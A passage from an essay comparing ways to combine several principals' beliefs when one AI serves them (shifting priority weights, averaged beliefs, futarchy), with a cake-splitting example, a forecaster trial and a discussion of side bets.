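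So the trial is weak evidence that the forecasters had better judgment. It also didn't test the full procedure. The forecasters predicted growth with a grant, not how much growth the grant would add, so a project that was going to grow anyway could beat one that needed the money. According to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025), they traded with play money and received rewards based mostly on their percentage profit. They had a reason to bet on unlikely outcomes with high payoffs, because they could win a reward but couldn't lose their own money.

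### Choosing between the designs

| | Shifting priority weights | Averaged beliefs | Futarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice and Bob each expect from the cake | 27 | 20 | 20, before any private bets |
| What a mistaken principal loses | Priority in everything the AI does | Influence over later forecasts | The money it staked |
| How a principal might cheat | Misstate its confidence or make its prediction come true | Exaggerate the risks that favour its preferred policy | Manipulate prices or the measure of welfare |

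The first design is efficient when judged by the principals' own beliefs, while the other two aim to be efficient when judged by a single shared forecast. Futarchy gives the principals the most direct reason to forecast carefully, since they lose money when they are wrong. It also lets each principal decide how much to risk, and one that stays out of the market keeps its full vote on what counts as welfare. But accurate traders grow richer and can spend their winnings outside the agreement, including on lobbying over the next vote.

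Principals can still bet with each other if the AI averages their beliefs. If the robot is going to split the cake, Alice and Bob can agree beforehand that whoever is wrong about the colour will hand over their half. Each then expects 27 again, and both would rather sign the agreement than fight. They have chosen to bet on one question and know what they could lose, whereas the shifting-weights formula would settle a bet on every disagreement in their priors, including ones they had never noticed. Laboratories could make similar side bets with computing time, and the contract could cap the amount. Side bets work only for things that one principal can hand to another, so two states couldn't use them to divide a single decision about whether their shared security system should retaliate.
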